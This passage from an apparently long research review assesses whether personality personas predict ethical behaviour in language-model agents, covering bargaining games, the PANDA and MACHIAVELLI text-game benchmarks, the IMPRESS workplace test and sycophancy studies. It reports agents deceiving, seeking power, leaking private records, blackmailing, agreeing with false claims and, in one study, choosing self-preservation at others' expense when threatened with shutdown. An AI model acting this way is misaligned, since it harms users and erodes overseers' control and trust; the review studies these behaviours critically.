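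A cooperation rate also combines behaviours that differ morally. Cooperating with a player who always defects may be generous or merely gullible, but defecting against one who always cooperates is exploitation. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), which changed a Mistral model's Big Five traits by altering its activations, separately measured troublemaking, exploitability, forgiveness and retaliation. These measures are better suited to questions about ethics.

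Personas with a life story had less effect than explicit descriptions of selfishness. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies of Portuguese characters, among them a profit-minded car salesman, a loyal teacher and a man who takes revenge when betrayed. Four open models played each character against GPT-4.1 mini in a 15-round game with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two players talked before each decision.

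Both players chose to split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and the small Ministral model split in every round of most sessions, whatever character they were playing. The two Gemma models varied more. Since GPT-4.1 mini had no instructions about how to decide, its tendency to cooperate may have led the other models to cooperate more.

Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the characters into five groups by their main Big Five trait. The agreeable and conscientious groups cooperated most consistently. The group labelled high in Openness had the fewest mutual splits and, along with the self-interested group, the most exploitation. This is again the opposite of a human result they cite, in which more open people cooperated more when real money was at stake.

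But this group had only two members, an emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk. Her detachment and his love of risk are more likely causes than Openness, since three of the five characters in the agreeable group were also high in Openness. When the prompt is a biography, it is difficult to tell which trait, if any, changed the behaviour.

### What the games leave out

All of these games permit selfish choices, such as a proposer keeping €32 or a player defecting. In the die-rolling tasks used to study cheating in people, by contrast, a false report is clearly dishonest, and Honesty-Humility predicts who makes one. Researchers would learn more about ethics from a game in which the profitable choice requires lying, such as the sender-receiver game that other teams have used to test deception in models.

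In Split or Steal, a player can promise to split and then steal. Leon and colleagues classified the topics and emotional tone of the messages but did not count broken promises. They have published the dialogues, so other researchers could count them.

Many of the prompts also direct the model to act on its persona. Ferraz and colleagues ask the model to respond based on its assigned personality. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses the Trust Game, in which the first player sends some money, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Its prompt includes the instruction "Condition your action on your persona profile." A model that follows this instruction shows that it can work out what a trusting or suspicious person would do. An agent working on a task usually has different instructions, and the games don't show whether a trait in its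 prompt would still affect its conduct when the task, the rules and the persona call for different actions.

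## Text-game agents steered by a personality classifier

In a text adventure game, the player types short commands such as "open window" or "take egg", and the game describes what happens next. Players earn points by solving puzzles, some of which call for theft or violence, so earning points can conflict with the character an agent is supposed to have. In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such games to test agents with different personality traits. Their method, PANDA (Personality-Adapted Neural Decision Agents), steers the agent with a personality classifier instead of putting the trait in a prompt. The classifier rates each command the agent is considering, and the rating raises or lowers the agent's chance of choosing it.

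The agents are also built differently from the chatbots in the bargaining experiments. A small language model proposes commands, and a separate neural network learns by trial and error which ones lead to points.

### A classifier trained on everyday behaviour

GPT-4 wrote the training data for the classifier. Lim and colleagues had it rewrite the items of a Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (SD3) as ten descriptions for each of the eight traits, five of high scorers and five of low scorers. GPT-4 also listed 300 everyday places, such as a kitchen or a garden. For each combination of description and place, it wrote five things the person described might do there, which produced 120,000 examples (80 × 300 × 5).

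Some of the trait examples have little in common with game actions such as fighting a troll in a dungeon. One psychopathy description, about immediate and severe retribution, became a person in a living room who disconnects the WiFi to punish someone for streaming too much. In the same setting, a Machiavellian persuades others to move the furniture to suit his own taste.

Lim and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to label a statement as high, low or neutral on a given trait. They report an accuracy of 98.59%, or 70 right answers out of 71, the number of items in the two questionnaires that GPT-4 had rewritten to make the training data. Accuracy was 83% on a different personality questionnaire and 51% on essays by people with known trait scores, compared with 33% for guessing.

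None of these tests used game commands, and some of the labels in the games look odd. In the published examples, opening a door counts as low psychopathy, picking up a ruby as high narcissism, and asking a commander about a private matter as high Machiavellianism.

### How the label changes a choice

For each command, the network estimates a value Q, which reflects the points it expects to follow. PANDA adds the classifier's label to this value:

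Q′ = Q + γ × C

C is 1 if the command is high on the trait, −1 if it is low and 0 if it is neutral. The weight γ is 2 for an agent meant to be high on the trait and −2 for one meant to be low. The agent then chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the adjusted values:

P(command) = exp(Q′) / sum of exp(Q′) over all the commands

Suppose a troll blocks a passage and the agent is considering three commands. The values and labels here are invented.

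| Command | Q | C for psychopathy | Q′, high psychopathy | Chance with no trait | Chance with high psychopathy | Chance with low psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack troll | 4 | 1 | 6 | 21% | 72% | 1% |
| Give lunch to troll | 4 | −1 | 2 | 21% | 1% | 72% |
| Go south | 5 | 0 | 5 | 58% | 27% | 27% |

The label has a large effect here because the three Q values are close. But it can change the difference between two commands by at most 4. If the network had learned that attacking was worth 9, the low-psychopathy agent would still score attacking (9 − 2 = 7) above sharing its lunch (4 + 2 = 6). A trait in PANDA is therefore a preference that a large enough reward can override.

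### Results for the 16 profiles

Lim and colleagues tested 16 profiles, a high and a low version of each Big Five and dark triad trait, along with an agent that had no trait. They did not test Honesty-Humility or the dark factor. The games came from Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures published by Infocom in the 1980s, including the *Zork* series. In ten of the games, every type of agent scored no points in more than 90% of attempts, so the averages below cover the other 15.

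The trait match compares each agent's commands at the end of training with those of the no-trait agent. It is positive if the agent's commands shifted towards the high end of its trait and negative if they shifted towards the low end. The last two columns show the trained agents' probabilities of choosing, from ten options, a command that GPT-4 had labelled highly psychopathic, such as killing a troll with a sword. Lim and colleagues took these commands from the games' expert solutions.

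| Trait | Game score, high | Game score, low | Trait match, high | Trait match, low | Psychopathic choice, high | Psychopathic choice, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.5 | 4.4 | 0.58 | −0.17 | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.22 | −0.66 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Extraversion | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Agreeableness | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.28 | −0.57 | 9.8% | 18.4% |
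| Neuroticism | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.53 | −0.33 | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Psychopathy | 6.0 | 5.3 | −0.31 | −0.58 | 25.5% | 1.4% |
| Machiavellianism | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.49 | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Narcissism | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.31 | −0.66 | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The no-trait agent scored 5.6. Only the high-Openness agent scored clearly higher, and it beat the low-Openness agent in all 15 games. This result is partly circular, because adventure games reward exploration and the classifier tends to label exploration as Openness. High Openness was also the most common high-trait label for commands in the expert solutions.

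High psychopathy improved the score slightly (p = .035), but this would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing eight traits. The main and appendix tables also conflict on whether the high- or low-psychopathy agent did better in one game, *Sorcerer*.

The high-psychopathy agent was the only one that failed the trait match, because its commands shifted towards low psychopathy compared with the no-trait agent's. Yet when the expert solution called for a psychopathic command, it chose that command 25.5% of the time, more than any of the other 15 profiles, which averaged about 11%. These situations may be too rare to affect the overall count. This comparison also leaves out the no-trait agent, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 25.5% and the low-psychopathy agent's 1.4% comes from raising psychopathy in one agent and how much from lowering it in the other.

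The low-Extraversion agent almost never chose the psychopathic command either, presumably because the classifier steered it away from bold actions in general. An agent can therefore avoid violence without having any trait we would call ethical.

Lim and colleagues also had three people play the games. Their choices matched those of the high-psychopathy agent most often (28.8%) and those of the low-psychopathy and low-Extraversion agents least often (1.4% each). The players were trying to win a game in which killing a troll opens a passage, and the classifier can't distinguish that motive from cruelty, so the result probably doesn't mean they were psychopaths.

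### The missing measure of harm

Lim and colleagues report no harm score for any profile, so they did not run the most direct test of whether a dark profile makes these agents behave worse, although the games already contained the necessary labels. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark to measure moral behaviour. Over six months, a group of students read more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelled every morally relevant event as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Theft has a severity of 2 and murder 3. An agent's immorality score for an episode is the total severity of its harmful acts towards others.

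Hendrycks and colleagues also built an agent with a scoring rule much like PANDA's, except that it subtracts 10 from a command's value if a classifier trained on moral judgements rates it as immoral. This lowered the average immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90, and the share of each game the agent completed barely changed (3.68% and 3.64%). The immorality score fell to 0.13 when the agent used the games' own moral labels instead of the classifier.

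A related experiment casts doubt on whether the high-psychopathy agent does more harm than an agent with no trait. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained an agent's command-proposing language model to avoid commands that a moral classifier rated as bad. The agent had a harm score of 1.26, on a scale that ignores severity. The score rose to 2.20 when they reversed the training to favour bad commands, but an earlier agent with no moral guidance scored 2.35. An agent that pursues only points may already do most of the harm the games allow. If so, a high-psychopathy profile would add little harm, and a low-psychopathy profile would have the larger effect.

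Lim and colleagues took their command generator from this work. If they used the version trained to avoid bad commands, the high-psychopathy agent would have had fewer psychopathic commands to choose from, which might help explain why it failed the trait match. They also compared their best agent's game scores with those of earlier agents, which they took from a table by Ammanabrolu and colleagues. That table also lists a harm score for each agent, but Lim and colleagues reprinted only the game scores.

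A harm score for each profile would still need careful interpretation. The labels ignore context, so killing the troll counts as bad even though the game requires it. In the expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral by these labels. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled situations in context, the workers agreed with the original judgement of good or bad 67% of the time, and with the full label, including who was affected and how severely, 24% of the time.

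### What the MACHIAVELLI benchmark counts

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. Thirty of the games are reserved for testing. The agent reads a scene and picks one of several options. The benchmark measures the agent's behaviour in three categories, not Machiavellianism as a trait.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe these categories. Power-seeking covers the agent's physical impact, money, social influence and effect on well-being, which the benchmark adds up over a playthrough. Disutility is the number of scenes in which the agent's actions reduce other characters' well-being. Ethical violations are acts that break a moral rule, and there are 13 types:

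- killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and intending harm
- deception, manipulation, breaking promises and spying
- stealing, trespassing, vandalism and unfairness
- any other wrongdoing

One act can count towards several scores. If the agent blackmails a merchant for gold, it manipulates the merchant, gains money and probably reduces the merchant's well-being. Power-seeking isn't necessarily wrong, however, since honest work also brings in money. The benchmark scales all three scores so that an agent choosing at random gets 100, and lower scores are better.

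According to the LessWrong post *porting machiavelli to inspect* (2026), a language model wrote the labels, and the benchmark's creators found that they correlated well with labels written by people. The post also reports results for recent Claude models, which were often no better than random choice. In a couple of cases they were significantly worse, with Opus scoring badly on vandalism and Sonnet on spying. These results are rough, because each model played each game only once and Opus played only 24 of the 30.

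According to the post, a language model sees only the current scene, so an agent can't carry out a deception over several scenes unless the text mentions the earlier events. It may also break a promise without having any information that it made one. This makes the benchmark an especially poor test of Machiavellianism, which involves patient calculation.

In 2024, Sabrina Shih used MACHIAVELLI to test the effect of a dark outlook more directly. She gave language model agents a prompt with misanthropic beliefs, which resemble the cynical view of people that is part of Machiavellianism. The agents behaved more harmfully, though less so when the prompt also told them to act ethically, and they made no more progress towards their goals. Beliefs about people differ from the harmful acts that the benchmark counts, so the result is less circular than it would be if the prompt had told the agents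 to be ruthless. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from a four-week project for a BlueDot Impact course, and Shih's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

### Labelling the act instead of the trait

Mujtaba and colleagues used classifiers that label the act itself. They first trained agents to earn as many points as possible in ten of the test games. They also trained a separate classifier for each type of act, such as deception or killing, on scenes from other games. When the agent has to choose, the two are combined:

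P(option) = (1 − α) × P(option, from points) + α × P(option, from act classifier)

The classifier favours options that are unlikely to involve the unwanted act. Suppose an agent seeking points would lie 80% of the time, and choosing by the deception classifier alone would lead to a lie 10% of the time. With α at 0.5, which weights the two equally, the agent lies 45% of the time. Developers add the classifier only after training, so they can change α or switch classifiers without retraining the agent.

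The table shows results averaged over ten games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns use the scale on which random choice scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 141.8 | 162.2 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harmful acts | 27.7 | 105.7 | 98.4 | 102.3 |
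| Act classifier, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 78.9 | 101.0 |
| Act classifier, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 64.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 103.6 | 107.4 | 80.8 |
| Llama 2 7B with a moral instruction | 12.4 | 97.0 | 108.0 | 77.2 |

Each agent with an act classifier avoids only one type of act. The deception and killing columns show the agents steered away from those acts, while the total for all violations averages agents with different target acts. Deception and killing therefore fall much more than the total.

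Mujtaba and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a moral instruction that Pan and colleagues had used with GPT-4, which tells the agent to be a good and moral person and not to lie, steal, harm others or be greedy for power. The instruction reduced violations from 103.6 to 97.0, from slightly worse than random choice to slightly better. It didn't reduce deception at all, although it forbade lying. When Llama reasoned about its options before choosing, the instruction reduced violations by less, from 100.3 to 97.5.

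This is not a fair test of moral instructions in general, because Llama 2 7B earned about as many points as random choice would. Its points barely changed when the moral prompt asked it to choose the most moral action instead of earning points. *porting machiavelli to inspect* reports that the original MACHIAVELLI code substitutes a random choice when an answer doesn't name a valid option. If Mujtaba and colleagues kept that rule, it may have pushed a small model's scores towards 100.

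The act classifiers reduced specific harms much more, but they also sharply reduced the agent's points. With α at 1, the agent earned no more points than random choice. The agent penalised for harmful acts during training had a better trade-off, earning 93% as many points as the agent trained only for points and committing about a third fewer violations. Its penalty also relied on act classifiers, which Pan and colleagues had built for immorality, disutility and power-seeking. Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as superior in ethical behaviour, which is true of the violation scores, but their agents achieve little in the games.

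The classifiers also raise many false alarms. The one for killing catches 94% of the options that involve killing, but only about 11% of the options it flags do involve killing, as calculated from its F1 score of 0.203 (the harmonic mean of the two percentages). An agent choosing between options can tolerate this because a false alarm only makes it more cautious, but the same error rate would be a serious problem in a warning system.

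### When a trait label could add something

PANDA's trait classifier and the act classifiers take the same input, a scene and a possible action. Calling the killing of a troll psychopathic only redescribes the act. For someone who wants an agent not to kill or deceive, the act label is therefore more precise and easier to check.

Act labels also seem to give better control. With α at 0.8, Mujtaba and colleagues steered the agent trained for points in both directions, and its deception score was 70.6 when steered away from deception and 158.8 when steered towards it. PANDA's psychopathy label didn't make the high-psychopathy agent's overall behaviour match the trait. The systems and games differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Researchers could easily run one, because PANDA's scoring rule is very similar to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. They would put each classifier in turn into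 the same agent, with the same weight, and compare the immorality scores.

Forbidding one harmful act may encourage another, which is one argument for a broader label. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents with lower scores for killing and physical harm tended to have higher scores for deception and spying, probably because the games often include lying as a milder alternative to violence. A general label for disregarding others would cover both violence and deception. But the label doesn't have to be a personality trait, since the training penalty for harmful acts already covered many types of harm.

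A trait label would be more useful if it could help predict an agent's harmful acts from its harmless ones, much as answers to questionnaire items about modesty predict cheating in people. Researchers could test this by running PANDA's classifier on the harmless commands in the first half of many playthroughs by differently trained agents. They would then predict harm in the second half from harm in the first, and check whether adding the trait scores improves the prediction. If it doesn't, a developer who can label harmful acts directly would have no reason to label traits as well.

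## Persona prompts in workplace-style agent tasks

In a workplace test, an agent has a job to finish, rules to follow and tools that would let it break them, in addition to any persona in its prompt. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such test, IMPRESS, which measures how often agents act unethically without being asked to.

A language model wrote the scenarios. Each one gives the agent a role, a problem, a log of recent events and messages, and a set of working tools. Every problem has an acceptable solution and an unethical one that the circumstances make tempting. In one scenario, an assistant summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital. Staff are pressing for the next summary, and one of the assistant's tools would send the records to an outside service that might process them faster.

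The scenarios cover five motives (avoiding oversight, gaining power, taking shortcuts, resisting shutdown or restrictions, and handling conflicting goals) and five kinds of harm (deception, coercion, encouraging violence, breaches of privacy, and corruption). The main set has 1,396 scenarios. GPT-4o judged from the record of each run whether the agent had taken the unethical action, and human annotators agreed with its judgement in 95% of a sample.

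Across 21 models, agents took the unethical action in 20.9% of scenarios on average, ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for a small Qwen3 model. The rate varied far more by type of harm than by model. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios that encouraged it, but used blackmail in only 0.3%.

### Eight mild personas

Chen and colleagues tested personas on one model, GPT-4.1, in 400 randomly chosen scenarios. They wrote four pairs of opposite personas, none of which mentions harmful intent. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 took the unethical action in 20% of these scenarios.

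| Trait | Persona | Unethical actions | Opposite persona | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude | Risk-tolerant | 25.75% | Risk-averse | 17.00% |
| Social preference | Self-first | 21.75% | Public-first | 17.00% |
| Planning | Short-term | 20.00% | Long-term | 17.25% |
| Thinking | Flexible | 19.50% | Meticulous | 19.25% |

Only the risk attitude pair differs clearly. If the runs are treated as independent, the p-value is about .002 for the risk attitude gap and about .09 for the social preference gap. Every persona faced the same scenarios, so a scenario-by-scenario comparison would probably be more sensitive. Changing the randomness settings moved GPT-4.1's rate between 18.5% and 20.5%, a larger difference than the one between the flexible and meticulous personas.

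The spread between models (14.9 percentage points) is larger than the spread between personas (8.75 points), but this doesn't show that the choice of model matters more, because there were 21 models and only eight mild personas, all tested on the same model. The risk-tolerant persona made GPT-4.1 behave about as badly as the worst model in the main test, but the risk-averse persona didn't bring it close to Claude 4.5.

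A small overall change can also hide many changes in individual scenarios. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, its rate of unethical actions fell from 20% to 17%. The instruction prevented the unethical action in about 8% of scenarios and introduced it in another 5%. They don't give this breakdown for the personas, but a persona that barely changes the total might still change which scenarios lead the model to act unethically.

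Chen and colleagues wrote these personas after reviewing psychological research rather than taking them from an established questionnaire, so they are not validated traits. The self-first persona comes closest to low Honesty-Humility or the dark factor, and it raised the rate by only 1.75 points compared with no persona. Risk tolerance had the largest effect, but it is neither a HEXACO factor nor part of the dark triad's definition, and it is close to the behaviour being scored.

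### A large effect with an uncertain direction

A persona can change an agent's behaviour a great deal even when its label is little help in predicting whether the agent will behave better or worse. Suppose a persona raises the rate of harmful actions by 20 points in half of all tasks and lowers it by 20 points in the other half. The average size of its effect is 20 points, but the average change is zero.

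With GPT-4.1, by contrast, the persona most people would expect to be safer acted unethically less often in all four pairs, although the gap in the last pair was only a quarter of a point. For example, the long-term persona acted unethically less often than the short-term one.

But long-term thinking had the opposite effect in another experiment. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models workplace dilemmas in which the ethical choice could get the model shut down, while the risky choice would preserve it but harm other people. When they added an instruction to prioritise long-term benefits, risky choices rose from 8.2% to 17.5% in Qwen3-8B, from 4.1% to 6.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.3% to 7.8% in a small DeepSeek model.

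The difference between the situations could explain this. In an office task, the harm from a shortcut often comes later, so a long-term view favours caution. An agent about to be shut down has no future unless it survives, so the same view favours self-preservation. The wording also matters, because Lu and colleagues' instruction warned that long-term value might require sacrificing someone's interests. A tester who had seen only the first experiment would have recommended a long-term outlook as a safety measure.

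Lu and colleagues also relate something like a trait score to behaviour. They measured how far the activations of three small models lay along a persona vector for self-preservation, and found higher values when the models made risky choices. However, the values came from the same responses as the choices, so they don't predict them.

### Extraversion, agreeableness and false claims

Sycophancy seems easy to predict from trait labels, since an agreeable character should agree with people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Floor* with a short prompt for the high end of each Big Five trait, plus a "Skeptic" prompt describing someone who questions assumptions and doesn't accept claims at face value. A user confidently stated something false, and the researchers recorded whether the model agreed with the claim or corrected it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's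 Nova Lite, which they describe as having had lighter alignment training.

| Persona | Claude agreed | Nova agreed | Nova's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% | |
| High Extraversion | 15% | 50% | +20 |
| High Openness | 15% | 45% | +15 |
| High Neuroticism | 20% | 45% | +15 |
| High Conscientiousness | 15% | 40% | +10 |
| High Agreeableness | 15% | 35% | +5 |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% | −25 |

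Zhang and colleagues conclude that enthusiasm and engagement make a model more sycophantic than agreeableness does. The evidence for this ranking is weak. Each percentage comes from only 20 answers, and the Extraversion and Agreeableness personas differ by three answers. If both had the same true rate, a difference that large would arise by chance about half the time. The rise from 30% to 50% isn't statistically significant either. The researchers report a p-value of .17 from a one-sided test, but the usual two-sided test gives .33.

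They argue that the overall pattern is more convincing than any one comparison. All five trait prompts raised Nova's sycophancy rate, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all use the same control result. If that result happened to be low, every persona would appear to raise sycophancy. If the prompts had no real effect, each of the six conditions would be equally likely to have the lowest rate, so the control would come out lowest about one time in six (ignoring ties).

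Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in character, but Nova's trait scores didn't reflect how the prompts changed its behaviour. With the high-Neuroticism prompt, its Neuroticism score fell from 2.0 to 1.0 out of 5 when it should have risen, yet its sycophancy rose by 15 points. Its Conscientiousness score couldn't rise because it was already 5.0 without a persona.

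The positive correlation between Agreeableness scores and sycophancy across Nova's seven conditions comes entirely from one condition, the Skeptic. The correlation, as calculated from the published figures, is .72 with the Skeptic and −.29 without it. The Skeptic had by far the lowest Agreeableness score (1.0) and the lowest sycophancy. Its prompt almost instructs the model to pass the test and also lowers the Agreeableness score, so pooling all seven conditions makes the effect of one instruction look like a trait effect.

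A much larger study supports the usual expectation about agreeableness. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 character descriptions and had 13 small models play each one. The models rated every character on 40 questionnaire items about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement.

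More agreeable characters agreed with users more often in nine of the 13 models, and the correlation reached .87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B it was −.48. These figures show how consistent the direction was, but not how much the behaviour changed. In Llama, a character one standard deviation more agreeable scored about 7 points higher on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 100. In GPT-OSS, the corresponding fall was only one or two points, because all the characters behaved almost alike. The reversal is therefore real but of little practical importance. (The abstract reports a largest Cohen's d of 2.33, while the largest in the results is 1.28.)

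The label can also help a developer choose between characters, but it doesn't show the effect of using a character at all. Llama's average sycophancy score was 36 without a persona and 5 across the 275 characters, and nearly all of the characters were less sycophantic than the plain assistant. Choosing a less agreeable character would reduce sycophancy slightly, but giving the model almost any character reduced it far more. As in other persona experiments, the character descriptions also come close to stating the behaviour being measured, since they range from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators.

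### From one model to another

Zhang and colleagues report that persona effects hardly carried over between their two models, Claude and Nova. They compared the models on 35 combinations of seven conditions (six personas and a control) and five tasks (sycophancy, mathematical reasoning, finding bugs in code, generating ideas and critical analysis). For each model, they ranked the combinations by a value that is apparently the change in score compared with having no persona. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.006, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and about 0 would mean they were unrelated.

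Taken at face value, the result means that a profile validated on one model has no validity on another, so someone who found an extraverted persona risky on Nova would have to test it again on Claude. But much of the comparison could not have shown a link between the models. Both already had perfect scores on the mathematics problems, and on sycophancy only one of Claude's six personas differed from the control, by a single answer. If personas don't change a model's responses, there is no ranking of personas to compare with another model's.

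The estimate is also imprecise. A correlation of 0.006 over 35 independent cases has a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.34, by the calculation used earlier for comparisons between models. The 35 combinations aren't independent, since they share personas, tasks and a control, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The result therefore can't rule out moderate transfer, but it does show that Claude was much less sensitive than Nova to these prompts, at least for false claims of this kind.

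With stronger personas and more data, the order of personas from least to most safe does carry over between models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave four models 25 Big Five and dark triad personas and about 380 harmful requests. They ranked the personas by how often each led to an unsafe answer, and the rankings for any two models correlated between .71 and .96. Low Conscientiousness and the dark triad personas tended to be among the least safe in every model, and high Agreeableness was the safest in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. The prompts describe extreme characters, such as someone "careless, disorganized, inefficient, negligent", which leaves less doubt about what the model should do. The study also tested only single requests to a chatbot, so the rankings might not hold for agents with tools.

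Models with a similar overall order of personas can still differ on any one persona. The "Calm Authority" persona, which combines high Conscientiousness, high Agreeableness and low Neuroticism, gave unsafe answers 15% of the time in Llama and 48% in Gemma. Gemma's rate was only 12% for high Conscientiousness and high Agreeableness together, and 15% for low Neuroticism alone, so the high rate for all three would be hard to predict from the trait labels. Fitz and colleagues likewise found that both the kind and the size of their Big Five effects varied between models.

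Whether a persona prompt's effect carries over from one model to another probably depends on the prompt. An extreme character whose description comes close to permitting harmful answers will probably be risky in many models. A mild trait prompt may change behaviour in one model but not in another, and companies are more likely to give their agents mild personas than villainous ones.

### From one task to another

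A persona may also behave differently from one job to the next, even in the same model. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) examined this with three investigation games that had the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, an IT fault and a diamond theft. In each, the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played ten personas based on learning styles, such as "methodical" or "social". The study did not measure ethical behaviour, but it is a clean test of whether a persona's effect carries over from one task to another.

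Within one story, some personas succeeded every time while others always failed. But the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Wang and colleagues then trained a program to recognise the ten personas from their behaviour in one game and tried it on another. The program was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

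The personas that kept a recognisable style tended to have descriptions that pointed to a particular action. To test this, Wang and colleagues rewrote two personas in abstract language. The social persona's preference for "conversation" became a taste for "collaborative epistemic exchange", and its consistency across games fell from .22 to .01. This drop is weak evidence because a consistency of .22 could have arisen by chance. The second persona, which originally aimed to examine every resource once, provides stronger evidence because its consistency fell from .86 to .37.

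A description such as "never mislead a customer" would probably carry over from one job to another better than "sincere and modest", but only because it names the conduct, which makes it circular as a predictor of ethical conduct. Behaviour can also vary between settings even when the prompt names the action. When Wang and colleagues told agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to reading, talking or testing, the share they devoted to that activity still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

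## Models fine-tuned on dark triad questionnaires

A persona prompt works only while it is in the conversation, but a trait induced by fine-tuning should still affect the model when nobody mentions it. In March 2026, Roshni Lulla, a psychology PhD candidate at the University of Southern California, and her colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to dark triad questionnaires. They also tested people, to check whether fine-tuning changed the models in the same ways that people with dark traits differ from others. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Lulla as wanting to find out how easily AI agents take on dark personas and whether they then behave as people with those traits do.

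### Dark traits in 318 people

In the first study, 318 people answered the Short Dark Triad (SD3) and an empathy questionnaire called ACME, and 277 of them provided complete data on a set of behavioural tasks. *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making* describes ACME's three scales, which have 12 items each. Cognitive Empathy measures understanding what others feel, Affective Resonance measures sharing their feelings, and Affective Dissonance measures having the opposite feeling, such as pleasure at someone's suffering.

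*Borderline personality symptom severity predicts reduced mentalization and affective empathy* explains that researchers score all three scales so that a higher number means more empathy. This makes the name of the last scale, Affective Dissonance, confusing, because someone with a low score takes more pleasure in other people's suffering.

The moral dilemmas follow a method from *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013). In an incongruent dilemma, harming someone breaks a moral rule but leads to a better outcome overall. An example is torturing a prisoner to find a bomb that would kill hundreds of people. In a congruent dilemma, the rule and the outcome both count against the harm, as when the bomb contains only paint.

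The deception task is a sender-receiver game in which only the sender knows what each option pays, and the receiver chooses an option after reading the sender's message. For example, option A might pay the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. A sender who writes that B is better for the receiver is lying to gain an extra dollar at the receiver's expense. Lulla and colleagues counted such lies and also scored "prosocial honesty", or telling the truth for the other player's benefit.

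The participants also played three games of risk and strategy. In one, they pumped up a virtual balloon that earned more as it grew but could burst.

Lulla and colleagues then predicted each person's SD3 scores from all the other measures using LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. The table shows how much of the variance in scores the regression predicted for people whose data were not used to fit it, along with some of its standardised coefficients.

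| SD3 score | Variance predicted | Affective Dissonance | Affective Resonance | Strongest behavioural predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 26% | −0.20 | −0.20 | Accepting harm in incongruent dilemmas (0.13) |
| Narcissism | −9% | −0.16 | 0.03 | Deceptive lies (0.09) |
| Psychopathy | 54% | −0.31 | −0.13 | None |
| All three combined | 30% | −0.25 | −0.08 | Accepting harm in incongruent dilemmas (0.05) |

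People who took more pleasure in others' suffering scored higher on every dark trait. The behavioural tasks added much less. Psychopathy was the easiest trait to predict, but the regression used only the two affective empathy scales, age and gender, so the result mostly shows one questionnaire predicting another. The negative figure for narcissism means the regression did worse than giving everyone the average score. The link between narcissism and lying is therefore fragile, although it is important to Lulla and colleagues' comparison of people with models.

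Other studies do link dark traits to dishonest choices. Appalachian State University's *Research from economics faculty on personality types and moral choice* summarises one by the economist David Dickinson. Lulla and colleagues' results suggest that such links are weak once empathy scores are included.

### Eight personas and what changed

In the second study, Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models: four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two Gemini Flash models and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model separately into eight personas: one each for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, one for the opposite of each trait, a "dark" persona that combined the three traits and a "light" persona that combined their opposites.

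The training data were answers to established questionnaires, always the most extreme answer for the persona. The Machiavellian set had 36 items, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy items for the GPT models. Half the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so that a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing.

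Each persona then completed the SD3, the empathy questionnaire, the dilemmas and the deception task five times. Lulla and colleagues left out the three games because a model can't play them in a single reply. The table shows averages across the seven models. SD3 and empathy scores run from 1 to 5, and the last four rows are percentages. The deception percentages are calculated from the reported averages, which imply three decisions of each kind.

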